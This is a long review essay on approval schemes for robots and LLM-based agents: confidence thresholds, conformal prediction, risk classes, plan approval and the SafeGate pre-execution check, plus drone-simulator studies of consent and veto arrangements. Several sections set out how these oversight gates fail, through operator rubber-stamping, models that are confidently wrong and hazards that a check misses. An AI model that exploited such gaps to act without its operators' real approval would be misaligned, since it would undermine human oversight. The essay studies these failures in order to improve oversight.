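Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, make this case for software agents. They found that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve individual operations, and one request to reorganise code could trigger dozens of prompts. They want approval to depend on risk, so that an agent could read a project file freely but would need permission to change a system file. In a controlled experiment they cite, one such system blocked every targeted attack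 and made the agent only 2 per cent less useful. None of the 21 products had adopted it by April 2026.

Asking less often can let more wrong commands through, because the operator can't reject a command they never see. If a rule sends a share *r* of the wrong commands to the operator, who catches a share *c* of those, the operator catches *r* × *c* of all wrong commands. In the earlier example, an operator who confirmed all 1,000 commands caught 70 per cent of the wrong ones. A rule that sends the operator 80 per cent of the wrong commands matches this only if the operator catches 87.5 per cent of those. Selective asking therefore needs a rule that misses few wrong commands and an operator who becomes more careful when requests are rare.

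Designers have four main rules for choosing when to ask.

| When the robot asks | What the rule uses | What it decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| When its confidence is low | A score for the proposed action | Ask if the score is below a threshold | A wrong action gets a high score |
| When the act is irreversible or near people | The action, object, force and place | Ask about every act in a listed class | The list has a gap, or the sensors miss a person |
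| Once for a whole plan | The list of steps | Carry out all the steps after one approval | The hall changes after the approval |
| When an automatic check cannot settle the matter | Known hazards and written safety rules | Authorise, reject or ask | The check misses a hazard |

### Low confidence

*Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar, 2021) sets out a general scheme for robots that ask when they are unsure. The robot works alone and tracks its own confidence, which drops after certain events, such as a loss of sensor data, or when a running score crosses a threshold the designers found by experiment. The robot then asks the supervisor to approve, decline or edit its decision.

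Designers must also decide what happens if nobody answers. The robot can wait, ask again, do something else in the meantime, or treat silence as an answer after a set time. If silence counts as approval, the request becomes a veto window, in which the robot goes ahead unless someone objects in time.

The supervisor may also step in without being asked, because a robot can't report an error it hasn't detected. For example, a laser scanner may miss a transparent obstacle, so the robot's confidence stays high as it drives towards the obstacle. When Sidaoui and colleagues tested the scheme on jigsaw puzzles, it did better than both full autonomy and help given only at the robot's request. The robot evidently didn't ask for help with some errors that a watching person could correct, so the operator still has to watch.

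### What a statistical guarantee promises

A threshold found by trial and error gives no estimate of how often the robot will still go wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes several next actions, the software adds the option "not listed here", and the model then scores each option.

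A robot can use a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask its operator for help. Suppose engineers want the right action to be among the robot's options at least 85 per cent of the time. They collect 99 example situations, mark the right action in each and record the score the model gave it. They rank these scores from highest to lowest and use the 85th, say 0.2, as the threshold. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.2. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its right action is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so that action has at least an 85 per cent chance of being kept. The robot carries out the action if only one is kept, and asks the operator to choose if there are several.

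The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but the robot then has to ask more often. In a kitchen test with an 85 per cent target, KnowNo asked in 67 per cent of trials with Google's PaLM 2 and would have asked in 86 per cent with the weaker GPT-3.5. In another test, with a 75 per cent target, an arm sorted toy food over several steps. Help raised its success rate from 38 to 74 per cent, but the arm asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials.

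The 85 per cent is an average over many situations, so it is a poor guide to the particular command on the screen. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the figure also depends on new situations resembling the examples. Ren and colleagues add that the software must describe the objects correctly, the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action, and the person must answer correctly. The kitchen robot chose the right plan in 87 per cent of trials but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. An operator who approves by habit does not meet the requirement to answer correctly, so the guarantee cannot show that a confirmation gate is safe from rubber-stamping.

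Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, extended the method to cover what the robot can physically do. Their software generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each. A model that handles images and text describes these results and scores them against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". If several options pass the threshold, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" passes, a person takes over the arm and corrects the movement. When a real arm sorted cups, people intervened in 6 per cent of steps, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and chose when to step in. The guarantee still assumes that the descriptions match what the arm will do.

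In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that it matters when a robot asks for help. They trained a program to estimate how far the robot's next action was from an expert's, and the robot asked for help when the estimate was high. They set the threshold by running whole tasks and counting failures. For one of their robots in simulation, most of the gain from help came from choosing when to ask. The robot completed 62.8 per cent of tasks without help, 65.5 per cent with help at random moments, and 72.0 per cent with the same amount of help at chosen moments.

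But that robot asked at 49 per cent of its decision points, and the expert was another trained program, which doesn't get tired, so the experiment can't show whether people answer more carefully when they get fewer requests. The guarantee also stops holding when the robot changes. Liu and colleagues store the expert's corrections for the robot to use later, so they have to set the threshold again on new tasks after each update.

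### Dangerous acts

Designers can also decide which actions need approval without considering the robot's confidence. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The software blocks forbidden actions, allows those on a safe list and sends the rest, including any the designers never thought of, to the operator. But an action on the safe list goes ahead even if someone is in the way.

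A better rule also takes the situation into account. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) calculates risk from the type of action, the area, the object, the force and the current state of the robot and its surroundings. Riskier actions need more approvals, and handling hazardous material may need several people to agree. In the container hall, driving down an empty aisle might need no approval, lifting a sealed container might need one, and lifting a leaking drum of acid might need two. The language model can't lower the risk class by describing an action differently, because separate software first converts each proposal to a standard type.

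Combining several risks into one score can hide a serious one. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to go to a place that isn't on the robot's map. The instruction scores 0.9 on one kind of risk and zero on the other two. Its overall score is 0.36, which is only high enough to trigger a question. The software therefore checks each risk against its own fixed limit first, and rejects this instruction outright.

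Some software agents let a language model decide which actions need approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025) prompts its model to require approval for irreversible or potentially harmful actions, and in uncertain cases. This handles unforeseen actions better than a fixed list, but the check again depends on the model's judgement.

These rules save less attention when more of the work is risky. Few of the software actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, but in a hall full of acid, most grasps would be classed as high risk, and the operator would again have to confirm nearly all of them.

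### One approval for a whole plan

The operator can also approve a plan once, before the robot starts. For the container robot, the request might show this list:

1. Drive to container 14.
2. Grasp container 14 by the rim.
3. Carry container 14 to the bay.
4. Put container 14 down in space 2.

*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces such lists from spoken instructions. A language model turns the instruction into a formal problem that specifies the objects present, the current state and the user's goal. Engineers have already written down what each robot action requires and changes. A conventional planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal. If the language model has set an impossible goal, the program finds no plan and the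 arm does not move.

The operator reads the list before anything moves and can correct it in ordinary language. In one demonstration, the user said "Swap the action order" and the system produced a new list. Sangchai and colleagues also built a version in which the language model writes the steps directly. In tests on 13 tasks, this version always succeeded. The version that used the planning program succeeded 91 per cent of the time, because the model sometimes wrote the formal problem incorrectly. The tests did not measure how often people notice a faulty plan, which matters most for a confirmation gate.

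The planning program guarantees only that the steps lead from the stated starting point to the stated goal. In simulation, the vision software named 85 per cent of objects correctly. If it misidentifies a container, a logically valid plan can still move the wrong one, so a picture beside each step would help the operator more than a proof that the plan is valid.

A long plan also gives an approval more time to become outdated. *LEASH* (2026) therefore adds an automatic check just before an irreversible step inside a long skill, such as letting go of an object. *AuthGuard-R* ties each approval to one version of the mission, so permission to enter one restricted room doesn't cover the others. A stop command is a weaker safeguard. In Sangchai and colleagues' system, a spoken "stop" took 1.41 seconds on average to work.

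### What an automatic check cannot settle

Software can make the easy decisions and leave the rest to the operator. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe SafeGate, which does this for instructions people give to a robot. It examines each instruction before the robot plans anything.

A language model first lists possible hazards based on the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. The hazards include physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities and dangerous after-effects. The model must also list missing information, such as what a bottle contains. Conventional software then matches each hazard to a template containing human-written conditions that prevent it.

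Fixed rules turn the result into a decision:

- SafeGate **rejects** the instruction if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone.
- It **defers** to a person if critical information is missing, if it can't tell whether a severe hazard is preventable, if the model is unsure about a critical hazard, or if a hazard has no template. In the last case, someone has to write a template before the task can go ahead.
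- It **authorises** everything else.

For authorised tasks, SafeGate combines the matching templates into a safety contract with three kinds of condition. Invariants must always hold, guards must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions stop the robot. For the container robot, an invariant might be that the container stays upright, a guard might be that the bay has a free space before the arm lets go, and an abort condition might be a person within a metre. SafeGate tests the plan against the contract before the robot moves, and rejects the task if repeated repairs don't fix the plan.

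SafeGate checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both times. Any violation halts the robot, and the planner can't override the halt. But the checks happen between actions, so SafeGate might not detect someone who steps into the aisle during a long drive until the drive ends.

Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on 230 written instructions. They compared it with two language models that received a single prompt and with two earlier safety systems that can't ask questions.

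| System | Safe instructions authorised | Unsafe instructions authorised | Ambiguous instructions deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate made no errors on 100 unsafe instructions, although its true error rate on them could still be as high as about 3 per cent. It also rarely interrupted people needlessly, deferring on 4.8 per cent of safe instructions, compared with 48.2 per cent for GPT-4o.

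SafeGate's results on ambiguous instructions are less encouraging. It should have asked about these, but it decided nearly three-quarters of them by itself. Obi and colleagues argue that its structured reasoning could resolve some of them, but they also say that its deferral needs more work. SafeGate is therefore much less convincing as a filter for deciding when to involve a person than as a filter against plainly dangerous instructions.

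In a simulated home, SafeGate blocked all 30 test tasks, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. Every task was hazardous, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored perfectly. The tests on a real robot produced only qualitative results.

SafeGate's fixed rules also depend on the language model's list of hazards. If the model overlooks a hazard and reports nothing missing, no rule applies and SafeGate authorises the task.

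### Wrong but confident

The main weakness of confidence-based rules is that a robot doesn't ask when it is confident but wrong. Godwin (2026) notes in *CalVLA* that a robot can keep issuing confident actions after its gripper has missed the object. He tested in simulation whether the confidence of OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, could distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. Given one attempt of each kind, the model's confidence picked out the failure about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so it was useless for deciding when to ask.

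Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, also found that these models' confidence did not match their success. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that changes too small to notice can take a robot outside the situations it was trained for, which makes failures hard to detect in time.

Statistical guarantees limit how often the robot is confidently wrong, but they don't show which of its decisions are wrong. With an 85 per cent target, the right action may be missing from the robot's options in up to 15 per cent of situations. If the only action that passes the threshold is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking.

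Better training can make a model's confidence a more reliable signal of when to ask. Godwin trained the model on successful and failed attempts, and its confidence then picked out the failure 74 per cent of the time. Average task success fell from 58 to 55 per cent, a drop too small to distinguish from chance in 100 test tasks. A small separate detector reached 64 per cent without changing how the robot moved. Both methods need examples of failure, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect with a real robot. Godwin didn't choose a threshold for asking, so nobody knows how many needless requests the improved signal would produce.

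The stronger reply is to require approval for dangerous acts regardless of the robot's confidence score. The operator then sees every request to lift a leaking drum, including those the robot rates as certain. But the software still has to recognise the drum. If it mistakes acid for water, it may give the grasp both a high confidence score and a low risk class. Rules based on location avoid this failure because the robot can ask before every grasp in the acid rows, however it classifies the contents.

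The robot can also test its assumptions before it commits to an action. *LEAF* (2026) instructs robots to make a small, reversible trial before any act they can't easily undo, such as lifting an object partway and checking the result. A trial lift could expose a bad grip on container 14 before the robot carries it across the hall. It wouldn't show that the leak was in container 15, because the robot could lift the wrong container just as easily.

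## Experiments that compared consent with other arrangements

Researchers have compared consent with other arrangements mainly by having people control simulated drones, and their results conflict. An early experiment favoured consent, one at MIT favoured a veto, and another found no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the participants' tasks.

### Early results in favour of consent

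Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) asked people to search for targets while controlling several simulated aircraft at once, either manually, by consent or by exception. They also varied the accuracy of a decision aid, which was right either always or 95 per cent of the time. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, report that participants performed clearly better by consent than by either alternative. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, adds that consent led to more efficient missions and better situation awareness than exception.

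Consent's advantage over manual control is weak evidence about the effect of requiring approval, because people working by consent also had software doing part of the job. Comparing consent with management by exception is more useful, because the software can do the same work in both and only the approval rule has to change.

In a second experiment, in 2004, Ruff and other colleagues again found poorer performance under exception, and also higher workload. Exception is supposed to save the operator effort, but Reynolds notes that these participants usually dealt with the drones' images themselves instead of leaving them to the software. They were therefore doing much the same work as under consent, but with a countdown running.

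### A timer that almost never ran out

Reynolds compared consent and exception in a drone simulator with 24 university students. Eight were training as pilots, eight were training as air traffic controllers, and eight studied human factors and served as novices. The drone followed a fixed route and sent back 15 images. In each image, the software drew red boxes around the vehicles it classified as threats, and it was right 80 per cent of the time.

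Under consent, the software did not process an image until the student had corrected any wrong boxes and accepted or rejected the image. Under exception, the software processed the image by itself after 15 seconds unless the student acted first or pressed a button to restart the timer. The students also had to respond to intruding aircraft and to a status light that changed colour. Each student flew one mission under each arrangement, in varied order.

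| Average result | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Images handled correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Time per image | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Time to respond to the status light | 8.4 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Time to respond to an intruding aircraft | 7.5 seconds | 6.9 seconds |
| Workload score from a questionnaire | 37.8 | 38.6 |
| Students' rating of their own awareness (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 4.19 |

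Neither these differences nor those between pilots, controllers and novices were statistically significant, although the pilots' lower reported workload came close. The two fastest students were the only ones who played computer games for more than five hours a week.

In this experiment, the students experienced almost the same arrangement twice. Consent and exception differ only when the operator doesn't answer, and these students nearly always did. They took less than four seconds per image, and none let the 15-second timer run out more than once. The experiment's small size matters less, because the accuracy scores were consistent enough to rule out a gap of more than about two percentage points in either direction.

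The students also had unusual reasons to pay attention. The best performer won $100, and students often said that the money or the competition kept them alert. The software was wrong about one image in five, which gave them good reason to check its work. They corrected at least three-quarters of its mistakes under both arrangements, but this is weak evidence of how carefully people would check a robot that is wrong once in 200 commands.

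Reynolds compares his results with an earlier experiment by Wasson (2005), which used the same missions and offered a $20 prize. Wasson's participants took 4.6 seconds per image under consent and 6.0 seconds under exception. Reynolds attributes slower times under exception to people letting the timer run out on some images. If they handled the rest at their usual speed, about 13 per cent of the images must have timed out. Accuracy was 89 per cent under consent and 88 per cent under exception. Software that is right 80 per cent of the time would cause about that drop if it handled 13 per cent of the images alone, but a one-point difference could also be due to chance.

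### A veto for overloaded operators

Mitchell and colleagues gave participants much more to do. Each person guided four simulated drones that had to destroy 19 targets in half an hour. Nine of the 12 participants were reserve officer trainees or serving Air Force officers. The researchers assigned three participants to each of four conditions.

| Condition | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired the weapons |
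|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of targets and times | The operator |
| Passive | A coloured timeline for each drone | The operator |
| Active | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and advice on which deadlines to postpone | The operator |
| Super active | The timeline, with a notice up to 30 seconds before each action | The computer, unless the operator vetoed the action |

All participants trained for at least 90 minutes and then completed two sessions. Unexpected events, such as a new target, a new threat area or a failing drone, forced a change of plan 7 times in the easier session and 13 times in the harder one. Their score, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, rose with correct strikes and damage checks and fell when drones hit wrong targets, took enemy fire or returned late.

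In the harder session, the veto group scored significantly higher than the active group (p = 0.032), but not significantly higher than the manual or passive groups. The easier session produced no significant differences.

None of the four conditions was a confirmation gate, so this result doesn't show that a veto works better than consent. In the active condition, the computer gave advice about the schedule, and the operator still armed and fired every weapon by hand. Level 5 of the automation scale, at which the computer acts after approval, was the most important condition for anyone choosing between a gate and a veto window, but Mitchell and colleagues left it out because they considered it similar to the veto condition. They treated the active condition as the closest match to Ruff's consent condition and were surprised that their results differed from his.

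The active group's low scores seem to have come from a feature unrelated to approval. Operators in every condition could ask headquarters to postpone a target's deadline. A request made *t* seconds before the deadline succeeded with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/450), or about 12 per cent at one minute and 86 per cent at 15 minutes. The operators knew that earlier requests were more likely to succeed, but they didn't know the formula.

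The highlighted busy periods encouraged the active group to keep making such requests. Operators in this group tried to fix the whole schedule at once, often kept trying until the last moment, and neglected drones that needed attention. A screen that encourages the operator to rearrange a robot's whole schedule might cause the same problem, but a request to confirm a single grasp wouldn't.

### Where the waiting came from

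Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long the drones waited for attention. On average, at least one drone was waiting during 346 seconds of each 30-minute session, or nearly a fifth of the time. The veto group had the shortest total, although only the difference from the manual group was clearly significant. Part of that advantage came from how waiting was defined. A drone counted as waiting if it had reached the time to arm and nobody had given the order, and in the veto condition the computer gave that order.

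Mitchell and colleagues attribute most of the waiting to operators not noticing that a drone needed them. This lost awareness accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Queueing while the operator dealt with another drone accounted for only 5 and 11 per cent. The researchers conclude that more autonomy can shorten the queue but can't eliminate the waiting caused by lost awareness, and that this waiting limits how many vehicles one person can supervise.

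These percentages depend on how the researchers classified the waits. They attributed a wait to lost awareness unless the operator was working on the waiting drone, or was busy with another drone and turned to the waiting one promptly afterwards.

That category may include drones that operators had deliberately abandoned. Mitchell and colleagues describe overloaded participants who ignored one drone to keep up with the others. In one session, a participant gave up on a drone's targets after several failed attempts to route it, and the drone circled for more than seven minutes. The participant was confused about the route but had not simply forgotten the drone. A louder alert would help an operator who had forgotten a robot, but it would only add to the burden of one who had decided to leave it alone.

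### Awareness ratings that depend on results

To measure awareness objectively, the researchers sent the operator 12 questions in a chat window during each session, such as how many targets had deadlines in the next five minutes. Operators had to answer while flying the mission, unlike in SAGAT, which freezes the simulation. The answers did not agree with a second measure based on observers' ratings, and the researchers dropped the questions and kept the ratings.

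Observers rated each session from 1 to 5 on four signs of awareness:

- how often a drone entered a threat area and took repeated hits without the operator stepping in
- how long drones circled at targets that they had missed or that were no longer on the list
- how many targets the operator missed through lack of awareness
- what share of the unexpected events the operator handled successfully.

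The first two ratings represented level 2 awareness (understanding), and the others represented level 3 (projection). Overall awareness did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.112). The veto group had the highest level 2 ratings but no advantage at level 3. Mitchell and colleagues think that these operators had more time to watch the map because they had fewer actions to perform, but that watching it did not help them predict what would happen, because they were less involved.

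The level 2 result may have a simpler explanation. When operators in the other groups forgot to fire, the drone circled at the target until someone noticed, which lowered their awareness rating. In the veto condition, the computer fired on time whether or not the operator was paying attention, so operators may have received credit for work the computer did. The awareness rating was also close to a second performance score, so it can't show whether operators who performed well knew more.

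Mitchell and colleagues treated slow replies in the chat window as a sign that an operator had little attention to spare. Across both sessions, the veto group replied about as slowly as the manual group. The computer did all the arming and firing for the veto group, but this didn't clearly leave those operators with more attention for other things. They may have needed that attention to keep track of what the computer was doing.

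### Firing at the wrong target

The MIT report's data don't show that the veto led drones to destroy more friendly targets, although its summary states that the veto condition had more such cases. Drones wrongly destroyed eight targets across all 24 sessions, seven of them in the harder sessions, and the difference between the conditions was far from significant (p = 0.878). The manual group did worst, even though it had no automation to become complacent about. The researchers suggest that its members were overworked or had settled into a routine of scanning the screens.

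A red message and a sound alerted the operators when a target had come off the list, so they did not have to discover these errors themselves. They then had to make sure that nobody fired at it. The three people in the veto condition correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times, out of a nominal 15 chances. They used the veto box for only five of these. For the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's plan, although this took more steps.

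Mitchell and colleagues see this as evidence that the operators understood the problem and weren't just clicking on whatever appeared. It also suggests that a confirmation gate should let the operator take a container off the robot's list from the same screen. If the owner of container 14 wants it left alone, rejecting one grasp leaves the container on the list, and the robot may propose the same grasp again ten minutes later.

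Overall, Mitchell and colleagues preferred the passive condition, in which the computer displayed a timeline but took no action. Its users had a relatively low workload, performed at least moderately well on every measure, and tied for the fewest wrong targets. Designers may therefore get much of the benefit they want from a new approval rule by improving the display instead.

### Keeping only the final decision

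Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested an arrangement closer to a confirmation gate. Twelve pilots, with an average of 1,183 flying hours, used a flight simulator to follow a flight path, watch five lights and four gauges for faults, and attack ground targets.

In one condition, the computer found the target and selected the weapon, but the pilot decided whether to release it. In another, the computer also released the weapon, and the pilot only had to count the targets the computer destroyed correctly. Each of these trials lasted six minutes and contained six targets. The pilots also flew shorter trials in which they did everything by hand.

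Pilots who kept the final decision responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average, compared with 3.81 seconds under full automation. This supports the idea that making regular decisions keeps a person alert to other things. But the same pilots followed the flight path more accurately under full automation. Both differences were barely statistically significant, and the pilots' ratings of workload and mood did not differ. The flight-path result needs particular caution because the printed error figures for manual and automated flying contradict the stated finding that automation improved accuracy.

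Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release, although he accepts that it is hard to weigh faster responses to a warning light against flying accuracy. For a robot operator, the balance would depend on what else they have to do. Faster responses might help an operator who also has to watch the hall for people, but one who is steering a second robot by hand might do better with fewer interruptions.

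Under full automation, pilots had to count the computer's successes and remember the total, which could have slowed them down, so the faster responses under consent may not have come from making the decision. Pilots took the counting job seriously, and a pilot failed only once to report the wrong weapon choice that Hancock had planted in the trial. To find out whether making the decision helps, an experiment would need a full-automation condition without the counting, or a consent condition with it.

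Hancock also did not test a veto. His result suggests that giving people the final decision may be better for some purposes than giving them no say, but it doesn't show that this is better than giving them 15 or 30 seconds to object.

### Why the results conflict

A simple calculation explains much of the disagreement about accuracy. Suppose operators leave a share *q* of announcements unanswered, the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a share *h* of cases are still wrong after a person checks them. If the unanswered cases are no harder than the others, the error rate is *q*(*e* − *h*) higher with a veto window than with a confirmation gate. In Wasson's experiment, the difference is 0.13 × (20% − 11%), or about 1.2 percentage points.

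When people have time to answer every request, *q* is close to zero and the two arrangements perform alike, as they did for Reynolds's students. Some of those students found the mission so easy that they were bored. The MIT participants were often overloaded, and overloaded operators leave things undone. When that happens, a computer that acts without an answer keeps the mission moving, whereas a gate would leave the drones circling.

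The benefit of letting software act without an answer depends on how reliable the software is. The MIT computer followed the firing rules exactly and went wrong only when the orders changed, so it was nearly always right to act. If it had chosen the wrong target one time in five, the same inattention would have been disastrous.

With highly reliable software, the difference in accuracy is too small to measure in a laboratory. If a decision aid is right 95 per cent of the time, and people catch half of its errors but leave 13 per cent of announcements unanswered, the veto window adds about three errors per thousand commands. An experiment would probably need tens of thousands of commands to detect that reliably. But a busy robot might carry out that many in a year, and some of the extra errors could involve acid.

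The MIT experiment had only three people in each condition, so one fast computer-game player could have noticeably changed a group's average. The researchers also compared the groups on ten measures, so a few differences could easily have appeared by chance.

The approval rule for one task may also matter less than whether it matches the rules for neighbouring tasks. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment by Calhoun and others in which people assigned sensor tasks to drones and then planned the drones' routes. They performed better on both tasks when the two had the same level of automation, apparently because they were less often wrong about what the system would do by itself. This is a problem for designs that ask for approval only at chosen points, because an operator whose robot waits for approval before grasping but not before driving may forget whether it will wait before its next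 action.

### From simulated drones to physical robots

All of these comparisons took place in simulators, where participants who made a mistake lost points and sometimes a cash prize. People might examine a request more carefully if the arm could really drop a drum. They might also become less careful over an eight-hour shift than they were in sessions of 30 minutes or less.

Waiting for consent may also matter less for the container robot. Each target in the MIT experiment had a 20-second firing window, and a drone that waited too long missed it. This favoured any arrangement that let the computer act by itself. The container robot usually has no such deadline, so it would gain less from a veto window, except when a container is already leaking.

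Yuan and colleagues' cup-sorting test used a real arm, but the arm didn't request approval for every movement, so the test doesn't compare a confirmation gate with a veto window.

A direct comparison would use the same robot, screen and proposed commands in both conditions, and change only whether the robot acts or waits when the operator doesn't respond. The operators would need enough other work to miss some requests, and the robot would have to make occasional mistakes that they could recognise from the picture. The researchers could then count the wrong commands the robot carried out and the correct ones it delayed.

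## Whether confirming keeps the operator aware of the situation

Supporters of confirmation gates expect an operator who must approve each command to know more about the robot's situation than one who only watches. Suppose two operators in a container hall have identical screens that show each planned grasp before the arm moves. One must approve every grasp, while the other can only watch. If the supporters are right, the first operator will perceive, understand and predict more of what happens in the hall than the second.

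Any awareness the operator gains from confirming commands has little value unless it extends beyond the command on the screen. For example, the operator should also know that a forklift has entered the next aisle and be able to take over quickly if the gripper jams.

### Active and passive processing

In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off from Detroit, and only one person aboard survived. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly, and the automatic system they relied on to warn them about such mistakes failed. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) uses the crash to illustrate the out-of-the-loop problem.

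Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* lists three reasons people lose track of automated work. They monitor poorly and trust the automation too much, the automation changes the feedback they receive, and they process information passively. A confirmation gate could help with the feedback, because each request shows the operator what the robot is about to do. Its supporters mainly hope it will make the operator process information actively.

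A related finding in psychology, the generation effect, is that people remember material better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it. An operator who has to work out which drum to move must look at the stain, the drum's position and the route to the bay, and can use that knowledge if something goes wrong. But an operator who only has to confirm reads the software's decision and can approve it without working anything out.

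Kaber and Endsley would not expect approval alone to do much for an operator's awareness. They class accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, along with monitoring, and call the person who does it a "passive information processor". By their account, both operators in the container hall are out of the loop, including the one who confirms the commands.

Confirmation requests could reduce the operator's awareness of the wider situation by drawing attention to a single command. While the operator compares a picture of container 14 with the text of the request, for example, nobody is watching the east door. The operator may learn more about the container in the request and less about everything else.

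### A navigation aid that failed

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using a specialist's rules, and then made the system fail. Their conditions followed a five-level scale that Endsley published in 1987.

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
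| Manual control | The person, without help |
| Decision support | The person, with the system's recommendations |
| Consensual artificial intelligence | The system, but it acts only if the person consents |
| Monitored artificial intelligence | The system, and it acts unless the person vetoes |
| Full automation | The system alone |

The middle level is a confirmation gate, and the level below it in the table is a veto window. This makes the experiment unusually relevant, because most others change several parts of the operator's job at once.

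People with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the expert system failed. Endsley and Kiris found that awareness depended heavily on how much control the person kept. They concluded that the most likely reason people lost awareness under automation was the shift from active to passive processing.

This supports the idea that involvement protects awareness, but it doesn't show that consent provides enough involvement. If awareness is good under manual control and poor under full automation, awareness at the consent level could still be close to either. The size of the trend across the five levels provides some evidence about which is closer, and it is easier to explain alongside the other experiments that used the same kind of score.

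### Better understanding with fewer choices to make

Endsley's next experiment, with Kaber, gave a result that did not fit the active-processing explanation well. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen and had to eliminate them before they arrived. There were always more boxes than the students could eliminate, so they had to decide which mattered most.

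The experiment used ten levels of automation, which differed in how the student and the computer shared the work of monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times without warning, and the student had to work manually for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked SAGAT questions.

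The levels differed significantly only on the comprehension questions, such as which tasks had priority and which were complete. The results for seven of the levels show this pattern.

| Level | The student's part in the decision | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Manual Control | Does everything | Poorer |
| Batch Processing | Chooses boxes and queues them for the computer | Poorer |
| Rigid System | Chooses from a limited list that the computer offers | Poorer |
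| Blended Decision Making | Approves the computer's choice or picks another option | Better |
| Automated Decision Making | May suggest options, but the computer chooses | Better |
| Supervisory Control | Watches and steps in if necessary | Better |
| Full Automation | Watches and cannot step in | Better |

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload*, also report lower workload when the computer made the choice. In their earlier account, they suggest that students who had to plan, choose and monitor at once had too little time to look at the boxes.

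Students understood the task better under Blended Decision Making, the consent level, but this doesn't show that confirming helped them. The researchers report no advantage for it over the levels where students merely watched. The improvement seems to have come from having less to decide, and full automation gave the same benefit without requiring approval.

The Rigid System result makes it even harder to attribute better comprehension to consent. Reynolds counts both Blended Decision Making and Rigid System as management by consent, because in both the computer acts only after the student decides. But comprehension was better with Blended Decision Making and poorer with Rigid System, perhaps because picking from a list took more effort than approving a choice the computer had already made.

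Each level had little data, with only six awareness trials and 18 freezes if the researchers divided the trials evenly. The students also had no other task, so the experiment could not show whether approving one thing makes people miss something elsewhere.

### Recovering when the automation fails

In the same experiment, students who had been doing more of the work coped better when the computer failed. Those who had selected boxes one at a time regained control faster and handled more boxes during the manual minute than those who had queued boxes in advance, under Batch Processing or Automated Decision Making. Kaber and Endsley think the students who queued boxes were concentrating on future tasks and overlooked what was happening at the time, including the computer's failure.

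This is some evidence that a request can draw attention away from the scene, although the distraction came from planning ahead, not from approving. A gate that shows the operator a queue of 12 pending commands might cause the same problem. Showing only the next grasp, just before it happens, would at least keep the operator's attention on the present.

Endsley and Kaber found that people recovered less well from a failure when they had not been carrying out the task themselves. At a confirmation gate, the software always carries out the command. A container operator who has approved 300 grasps has had no practice moving the arm, the skill they need to free a jammed gripper by remote control.

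Students under Automated Decision Making were among those who understood the task best, but also among the slowest to recover. A designer who measures only what operators know when the screen freezes could therefore choose an arrangement that leaves them badly prepared to take over.

### Eighteen experiments combined

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend the general rule that as automation takes over more of the work, people and machine together perform better in routine conditions, but the people cope worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

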